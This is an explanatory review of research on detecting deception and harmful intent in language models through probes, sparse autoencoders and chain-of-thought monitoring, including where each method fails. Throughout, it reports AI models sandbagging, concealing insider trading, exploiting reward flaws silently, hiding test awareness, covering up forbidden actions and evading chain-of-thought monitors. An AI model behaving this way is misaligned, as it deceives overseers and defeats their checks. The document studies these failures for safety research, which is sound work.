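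Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on pairs of plain sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In two of the three layers, they had learned to detect negation, giving plain sentences an average score above 0.96 and negated ones an average below 0.04. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem allows this kind of failure, and here it arose without anyone deliberately adding a distracting feature. Subtracting each group's average should have prevented it, but the reported figures come from probes with a hidden layer, which can detect other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results for the other variants they tried. GPT-J, the only model of LLaMA's type in the original CCS paper, was also only about 62% accurate.

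They argue that adding more rules of logic would not solve the problem, because many other properties are as consistent as truth, so consistency cannot single it out. For example, the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 for any claim A, including "this sentence is true and commonly believed".

Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. Researchers including Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan had argued that a system that only predicts the next word cannot track what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about making money, but she needs beliefs about companies to do it. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text. They consider it largely an empirical question whether any model does this, and they accept that accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some settings.

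### How far the critiques reach

| | Farquhar and colleagues | Levinstein and Herrmann |
|---|---|---|
| What they ruled out | That a low CCS loss shows that a probe has found knowledge | That either method, as rebuilt for LLaMA 30b, reliably detects truth in negated sentences |
| What they left standing | Probes trained with labels, and pairs of contrasting texts as a research tool | The possibility that models have beliefs, and that better probes could measure them |
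| What they said about scope | Their experiments cover only current methods; they expect similar trouble for later ones but call this speculation | More varied training data or better normalization would probably help, but their conceptual objections would remain |

"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" tests two methods on one model, so its title is much broader than its findings. The abstract does not name the model, but the summary Levinstein and Herrmann posted online, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, does.

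Later papers on probing have tended to cite the critiques narrowly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the distraction problem to a faulty assumption in CCS that truth is the most prominent difference left after the effect of the final word is removed, and proposes a new way to normalize the activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, cite Levinstein and Herrmann for showing that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated sentences. The citation is accurate, except that Levinstein and Herrmann had rebuilt the probes on a different model.

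Papers can also omit a critique. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) lists CCS among the uses of probes for detecting "latent truthfulness" and repeats Hewitt and Liang's warning about accuracy, but it mentions neither critique. None of these papers treats the critiques as discrediting probing as a whole. But they were all written by people who build probes and so have a reason to read the critiques narrowly. Readers who see only the titles may draw a much broader conclusion.

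### Supervised probes for deception

By 2025, researchers were training supervised probes to detect the intention to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Llama 3.3 70B the same factual statements under instructions to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then trained a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had received. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. However, the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the choice of training method mattered most for telling deception apart from unrelated text, and less for telling it apart from honest answers.

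Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten datasets, and the average AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 when the model had explicit instructions to lie, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset whose prompts pressure the model to deny facts it has learned.

Changing the training instructions improved the probes' scores. A single probe chosen for its overall performance averaged 0.721, and picking the best of 23 types of instruction for each dataset gave 0.797. The higher figure is an upper bound and doesn't predict performance on new data, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to choose the instructions. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets,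 so the activations separate honest from deceptive answers, though these probes may be relying on quirks of each dataset.

Yoo and Skapars studied why probes fail to transfer. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other datasets, where it scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and asked a language model to judge from examples which components reflected deception in general. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Selecting components using labelled test data raised these scores to 0.929 and 0.832, so much of the original failure came from how the probe weighted the information in the activations rather than from missing information.

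Yoo and Skapars call even their strongest claims "still quite narrow". They used one model and one training dataset, and they did not alter the components to check whether these affect the model's behaviour. However, their results show that a low transfer score is weak evidence that a model has no usable representation of deception.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of data. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could not detect deceptive arguments from models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70% to 80% accurate on models above 7 billion and more than 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. Generalizing from the smallest models to the larger ones would therefore have been a mistake.

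*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 models, and all four worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. Cooney also trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked those beliefs in their chains of thought. The probes did much worse on these models. A disputed study of RLHF had also reported this failure. A detector that read the chain of thought still achieved 82% accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were readable there. The paper's abstract concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. The accompanying forum post of the same title adds that the detectors may still be useful alongside other tools.

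Role-play causes trouble for supervised probes, as it did for CCS. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and ran eight existing probes on 8,916 of their responses. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. Von Klinski and colleagues call current lie detection probes "far from reliable" but recommend better training data rather than abandoning the approach.

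A perfect truth probe could still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when its false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The researchers ran the probe on GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while replaying transcripts of Gemini agents through that model, so it could detect signs of deception in the transcripts but not anything that existed only in Gemini's activations.

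### Probes in production

Developers have had more success with probes that detect dangerous requests from users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Several of the same researchers had earlier found that linear probes did better than SAEs at a similar task.

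The researchers' main difficulty was long prompts. Training on these takes a lot of computation, so they trained on short prompts and tested on some that ran to nearly a million tokens (words or fragments of words). A standard linear probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, because a few harmful lines barely changed the average over a long prompt. The researchers' preferred design computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. With the same short training data, it missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Summarizing the first result as "probes fail on long inputs" would therefore be too broad without naming the kind of probe.

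False alarms matter a lot because nearly all users are harmless. The preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, that would mean about 70 false alarms for every attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a filter. The probe's result is accepted when its score is clear, and a language model reads the prompt when the score is borderline, which happened about 8% of the time. In their tests, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty was large.

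This success is limited evidence for lie detectors. An expert can usually read a prompt and tell whether it asks for help with an attack, so good labels are available. But to label a lie, someone has to know what the model believes.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a study of misuse probes, uses labels from another language model and excludes from its evaluation any passages that model did not label. It lists two open questions, whether the probes transfer to other deployed systems and whether they can be extended to other dangers, such as biological weapons. Each new danger would need its own training data and tests.

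## DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders

Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would remove the need for labelled examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in informal research notes that SAEs had done worse than linear probes on one practical task. They also said that the team would give basic SAE research a lower priority. Readers have sometimes confused the finding with this decision about how the team would spend its time.

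### Training an SAE

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, with one entry per feature, and the decoder uses z to rebuild x:

z = f(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bz + b

Training adjusts A, B, a and b. The function f sets small values to zero, and a feature whose entry is zero is inactive. Each column of B is the pattern that one feature adds to the rebuilt activations. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over a large amount of text:

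L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps the list sparse. Without the penalty, hundreds of thousands of features could be active at once, and the list would be no easier to read than the original activations. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. One commonly used SAE has about 131,000 features, of which an average of 114 are active at a time.

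Neither term measures whether a person can understand a feature. Researchers check that afterwards, usually by having a language model describe the passages that activate a feature and then use the description to predict where else the feature will be active.

Averaged over many tokens, the penalty equals λ times the sum of the features' firing frequencies, so it also unintentionally allows some features to fire very often if others fire rarely. Ten features that each fire on 5% of tokens incur the same penalty as one that fires on 41% and nine that each fire on 1%. Smith and colleagues found that SAEs do develop features that fire very often, and that many of these seem impossible to interpret. They tried adding a term proportional to the square of each frequency, which penalizes the second arrangement much more heavily. The frequent features largely disappeared and reconstruction got slightly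 worse, but the team was unsure whether this was an improvement. The features might have been meaningful, or the new penalty might just have split them into rarer ones that were equally hard to interpret.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the early hopes for SAEs as very ambitious. SAEs were supposed to find unknown concepts, represent each one crisply, and ideally break a model's activations down completely into interpretable parts. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so researchers mostly compared SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team writes that it spent much of 2024 on such work. It says it would have learned more from practical tasks, because it was unclear what a somewhat lower error was good for.

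### Detecting harmful prompts

Smith and colleagues chose a practical task: detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, including in prompts unlike the training data. They expected SAEs to help because a linear probe that uses thousands of activations can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should be less likely to do this if those features correspond to real concepts.

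The training set combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless requests from another. The researchers added jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model to ignore its safety training) to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking the model only to count the words. The unfamiliar test set used other collections, two new jailbreaks and new innocuous instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the unfamiliar test set had 3,850. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

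| What the probe reads | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations (linear probe) | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse, though the best came close in some cases |
| Between about 5 and 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| The activations as rebuilt by the SAE | About 0.002 lower | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

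The last row shows the approximate effect size, which summaries of the post tend to omit. A probe on the rebuilt activations would have an AUROC of about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts. That is strong by most standards, but it means the probe would rank a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the linear probe.

The researchers suspected the comparison was unfair because they had trained their SAEs on ordinary text rather than conversations. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe.

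SAEs did help the team find accidental differences between its harmful and harmless prompts. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two seemed to be a feature for question marks. The team then found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. It removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, because the linear probe would otherwise probably have learned the same differences and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

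### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for this task, while a linear probe finds a usable direction in the activations. They offered several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. The accidental differences may also have had features as clean as those for the real differences. The team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, and it declined to extrapolate to every case of this kind.

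The researchers called the results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own." Other groups had found that SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from models and at steering their behaviour. The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved simple or contrived tasks. SAEs also had known flaws, such as features that stay inactive on some examples of their concept. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they beat the baselines should be easier to find.

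The post attaches many qualifications to its negative results. The team did not think SAEs were useless, would keep them as a tool, and did not want everyone to stop working on them. It expected SAEs to help with puzzling model behaviour, and said it might return to researching them if someone made progress on the method's main problems. It also called a new design, the Matryoshka SAE, a hopeful sign. The researchers said they could not confidently predict which flaws future SAEs would have, because fixable flaws are very hard to tell from fundamental ones.

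The post announced a staffing change, but it also gave the DeepMind team's considered opinion of SAEs in general. The team wrote that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and "plausibly never will", and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provided the strongest supporting evidence in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published at ICML. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they tried five ordinary kinds of probe and selected the one that did best on a validation set. They then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether the selected probe did any better on new data.

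With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, since an SAE loses some information. They hoped for better results under four difficult conditions:

- training sets as small as two examples
- classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%
- training labels of which up to half were wrong
- test prompts that differed from the training prompts, for example because they were in another language

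SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. For the last two, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a standard linear probe because the validation set would have been misleading. In one failure, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

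Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combine information from the whole prompt, and Kantamneni and colleagues initially found something similar. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both methods used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes used the whole prompt. When the baselines also used the whole prompt, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

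SAE features also exposed faults in the datasets, as they had at DeepMind. One feature picked out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Another showed that, in a collection of human and AI writing, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. An ordinary linear probe could find both faults. But in a forum summary, the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describe two advantages that the win rates do not measure: the SAE made the work considerably easier, and their baseline would probably miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

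Kantamneni and colleagues limit the scope of their result in the published abstract, writing that they "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks". They also say that the paper is a single data point rather than a wholesale critique, and that probing is only a proxy for usefulness. Yet they begin their conclusion by saying that the study reveals "fundamental limitations in current SAE methodologies", which a reader looking for a verdict could easily quote instead.

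The authors are less careful about progress over time. Across eight SAE designs, newer ones did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. In the forum summary, they report this as a finding that SAEs were not getting better. The data are also compatible with slow improvement, so this is the common mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. They do add that any improvement is marginal at best.

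The two studies are also less independent than they look, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on the same public collection of SAEs, applied to layer 20 of two versions of the same model. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another group, which makes it less likely that the failure was specific to Gemma.

### SAEs or interpretability?

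Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected on X that the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong conclusion about what failed, and later copied the exchange into the comments on the post. Nanda had written that a complete and crisp breakdown into concepts should have worked better. Marks disagreed because even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested the hypothesis that a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Marks valued the results as evidence about the limits of interpretability in a setting where there had never been much reason to expect it to help.

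Nanda replied that if SAEs are justified by their usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with SAE probes that were slightly worse, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He also said that this experiment was only one reason he had changed his mind, and that it was awkward to present his overall change of view alongside it. His team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

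Marks seems right about the logic. Under one of the explanations Smith and colleagues list, even a perfect SAE would fail the test, so failing it cannot show that an SAE is imperfect. Nanda's reply is a better argument about usefulness than about whether SAEs find real concepts. Another commenter argued that a model may have its own concept that differs slightly from what people mean by "harmful", in which case an SAE that captured the model's concept faithfully would do worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

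Marks argued that when a method from outside interpretability beats SAEs, the lesson is usually that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought. He counted a linear probe as such a method if researchers use it only to classify. On this reading, the finding is weaker evidence against SAEs than the team claimed, but it is also evidence against interpretability, a much larger research programme. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, agreed with most of this and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general.

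Marks did accept one kind of probing experiment as fair, in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version in which a language model ranked the features by relevance. Discarding the less relevant ones raised the AUROC on unfamiliar prompts by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost in moving from familiar to unfamiliar prompts.

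### From a change of priorities to a verdict

Later summaries often report DeepMind's decision without describing the experiment. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a reference page on the field, says that "DeepMind deprioritized SAEs after limited safety application results". This is true, but it doesn't mention the task, the baseline or the team's continued use of SAEs. It also omits what may be the most useful result for safety, which is that a linear probe worked almost perfectly while using little compute. Elsewhere, Longterm Wiki labels its link to DeepMind's post "deprioritizes SAE research".

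The team put its decision to move away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the paper's title, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The title limits the negative results to "downstream tasks", meaning practical uses of a method, but it doesn't limit the decision in the same way. Someone who reads only the title learns that a leading laboratory is moving away from a method and will probably assume that the method failed.

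One post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, went further and cited DeepMind in support of the claim that SAEs are fundamentally wrong. Smith and colleagues had said they could not reliably tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, so their results do not support the word "fundamentally". Other readers noticed the qualifications. The curator who added the DeepMind post to the forum's curated list praised it for being well calibrated about how far the researchers had changed their minds.

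Some readers therefore treated the change of priorities as a scientific verdict, though a few examples cannot show how common this was. A team can reasonably stop working on a method that works if something else looks more promising or other people are already doing enough. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind explained that it had lowered the priority of SAEs "not because we thought the technique was useless" but because the benefits did not seem to justify the field's level of investment. This is still a judgement about the method, but it depends on how much the field was investing, and a reader can accept all the experimental results without agreeing with this judgement.

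### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) proposed a more precise boundary in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, accepted at ICML 2026. They argue that SAEs are poor at detecting or changing something a researcher can already name, but powerful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Detecting harmful intent is a task of the first kind, while finding the question-mark feature is of the second, because nobody at DeepMind had suspected that pattern was in the data.

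The distinction fits the evidence well. If researchers can name a concept, they can usually collect examples and train a probe to detect it, and this direct training gives the probe an advantage over an SAE. The DeepMind team reached much the same view in its December 2025 post, which credits SAEs with helping to extract a model's hidden goal and to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

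However, a method can be good at discovery without being better than the alternatives. Linear probes also found the dataset faults, and Marks noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in an exercise where researchers looked for a model's hidden goal. The negative results on known concepts come from comparisons with strong baselines, while much of the support for discovery is individual successes. The boundary Peng and colleagues draw may therefore partly reflect which uses researchers have tested most strictly.

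In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues published a harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could compare the SAEs' features with the true ones. The SAEs reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71% of its variance, but recovered only 9% of the true features. The result bears directly on whether SAEs can discover unknown features, because the SAEs were given none of the features in advance.

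The result is very damaging to the hope of a complete inventory. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents some dangerous plan, and that an SAE would have a feature for it 9% of the time if it did. If the auditor searches the SAE and finds nothing, the probability should fall only to about 48%. Not finding a feature for deception would therefore be almost no evidence that a model isn't deceptive. (Real activations may be easier or harder to break down than artificial ones, so the true figure could be quite different.)

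A tool that finds only 9% of what is there can still make a more modest kind of discovery by turning up something important, provided the features it finds are real. The question-mark feature, for example, was useful even though nobody knew what else the SAE had missed.

Korznikov and colleagues cast doubt on that too. They compared ordinary SAEs on real activations with versions in which they had fixed part of the SAE at random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and were about as good in tests of probing and of editing a model's behaviour. The paper calls this a match, which depends on whether a difference of 0.03 matters. Even if it does, SAEs can evidently get most of their interpretability score without learning every part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier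 work in which SAEs and other methods produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts still helps in deciding where to use SAEs, but "discovery" should mean only that SAEs suggest hypotheses, which researchers then check in some other way. The DeepMind team made such a check when it looked at its datasets and confirmed that only one of them contained questions. If nobody can check a hypothesis suggested by an SAE feature, it remains unconfirmed.

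### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team also announced a change in priorities. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, which SAEs were meant to help with. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but many of the reasons for the change are problems that have become urgent. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative, both at Anthropic and at OpenAI, which has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6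 Sol.

The team gave up full understanding as its main goal, but it still studies how models think and generalize, and it still reads activations. Its newer tools translate activations into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, a second copy rebuilds the activation from that description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The method keeps the SAE's reconstruction goal but replaces the list of features with a written explanation. It also shares a weakness with SAEs, because training does not directly reward explanations for being true.

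In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these explanations revealed cases where the model recognized that it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company had not abandoned SAEs either, since researchers in its fellows programme presented a new kind as recently as June 2026.

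Early coverage of the announcement was favourable. *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), which the Chinese news site Sina reposted five days later, has a headline describing a turn from understanding the internal mechanisms of large models to building a scientific foundation for AI safety. This overstates the break, since the team is still studying how models think. But unlike the short summaries of DeepMind's decision, the headline includes the researchers' new direction, so it reads as a report of new plans rather than of a method's failure.

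## Findings that chains of thought are unfaithful

Anyone can read a chain of thought without an SAE or a probe, so the main doubt about the method is whether the text is faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition from earlier work, that a chain of thought is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

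An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful. Suppose a model asked to repair a program deletes the failing test instead, and writes that it is doing so to tidy up old files. The stated reason is false, but anyone who reads the text learns about the deletion. Safety monitoring depends mainly on whether the text contains enough information to catch bad behaviour. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* calls this property monitorability and treats it separately from faithfulness.

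### The hint test

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on twelve models in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
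4. Have another language model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of cases with an acknowledgement divided by the number kept in step 3. If a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200, its rate is 25%. The other 800 answers are excluded, so the rate is not the share of all chains of thought that are faithful.

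Step 3 assumes that the hint caused the switch. In METR's study of the test, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answers, those 16 switches would have looked like secret use of the hint. Hints that point to a wrong answer, like Young's, largely avoid this problem.

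### Three studies from Anthropic and its collaborators

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, they arranged the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. (Elsewhere in their paper, Barez and colleagues give 36% as the share of cases in which models changed their answer, which is a different quantity.)

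Lanham and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, changed the chain of thought instead of the question. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In two of their four tests, they cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't needed the written reasoning to reach its answer. The results depended heavily on the task, with the reasoning changing the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

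The results of the other two tests favoured the view that chains of thought are faithful. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning does not come just from the extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than the larger model did. They concluded that chains of thought can be faithful if people choose the model and the task carefully.

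In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a fake answer key and leaked grading code. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. The researchers also trained models in settings where the models could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw. In most of these settings, the models learned to exploit the flaw but almost never said so.

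Chen and colleagues concluded that monitoring chains of thought is a promising way to notice bad behaviour during training and testing. But they thought it unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably in settings like theirs, where the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning. Samuel Bowman, who had warned his field about overstating failures, is a co-author of all three studies. Two of the titles state only that models "don't always" say what they think.

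### Too much trust and too little

Many researchers continued to treat chains of thought as explanations after 2023. Barez and colleagues reviewed 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chains of thought in a model or a dataset, and estimate that 244 present the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. They report higher shares in high-stakes fields: 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems, 16 of 42 on medicine and one of four on law. Four papers are too few to support a conclusion about law.

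The count is good evidence that trust in chains of thought is common, but weaker evidence that teams dismiss the earlier findings. It does not show how many of the 244 teams knew about those findings, and a team can call a chain of thought an aid to interpretation while accepting that it is imperfect. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication. They object only to treating them as sufficient without further checks, a qualification their title leaves out.

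Other readers, by contrast, overstated the findings. METR wrote in 2025 that "people often use these results to conclude the CoT is useless" for analysing and monitoring AI systems, though it did not count such people. One example is *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about the study by Chen and colleagues. He concluded that monitoring the text, at least on the surface level, "won't work when it counts". Chen and colleagues had said only that monitoring might not catch rare catastrophes in settings where models don't need to write out their reasoning. Mowshowitz dropped the condition about the setting, but his post describes the experiment accurately and says that unfaithfulness is usually not sinister.

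News headlines dropped more of the finding's scope. VentureBeat's *Don't believe reasoning models' chains of thought, says Anthropic* turned a finding about models not mentioning hints into general advice. Computing's *AI models are hiding their reasoning on purpose* added a claim of intent, which the hint test cannot detect. The figure in IBTimes UK's *AI's 'Thinking' Text Is Hiding the Real Reasoning 75% of the Time* is 100% minus the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the headline applied it to AI in general. The headline also credited the warning to researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, because the article was mainly about a later joint paper, which calls monitoring chains of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

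Journalists could have stated the scope without making their articles longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reported that monitoring helps identify common problems but is unreliable as the only safeguard, and is weakest on tasks that don't require detailed reasoning.

### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist (2024) objects to a general mood in which only a "chump" would trust a chain of thought. The essay predates the study by Chen and colleagues, so it covers only the two papers from 2023. Nostalgebraist argues that nobody knows how a model reaches its answer, so researchers test something easier: whether the answer depends on anything besides the chain of thought. People's explanations would also fail this test, since they never list every influence on a decision.

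The essay compares the test with inserted mistakes to an experiment in which a machine takes over your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets you finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you truthfully say "French", the experimenter marks you as unfaithful because you ignored the reasoning you had just spoken. A larger model knows more answers in advance, so it will more often be marked unfaithful for this reason, and a lower score need not mean that it is hiding anything.

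This is a good objection to the test that inserts mistakes, but a weaker one to the test that cuts the reasoning short, because that test adds no false statements. The two tests ranked the eight tasks almost identically. Still, an unchanged answer in either test may mean only that the question was easy. Lanham and colleagues had proposed this explanation for their result on larger models, and they listed as a key limitation that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning. The essay is therefore mainly a criticism of how people used the paper.

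The essay concedes that chains of thought leave things out and sometimes "lie", and that training which penalizes honest reasoning could make them unfaithful in a more worrying way. Its author later added a note saying that the essay's account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment was confused, but that this didn't change the conclusion.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post did not dispute the result of the study by Chen and colleagues, but argued that it was weak evidence about the cases that matter most for safety. The commenter reasoned that a model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything. Planning to deceive its developers would take many steps that depend on each other, and a model that can't do these steps internally has to write them down. The commenter's biggest concern was that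 models would become better at unwritten reasoning.

Chen and colleagues found that faithfulness fell on harder questions, but the hints were just as easy to use on those questions, so the finding does not contradict the point above.

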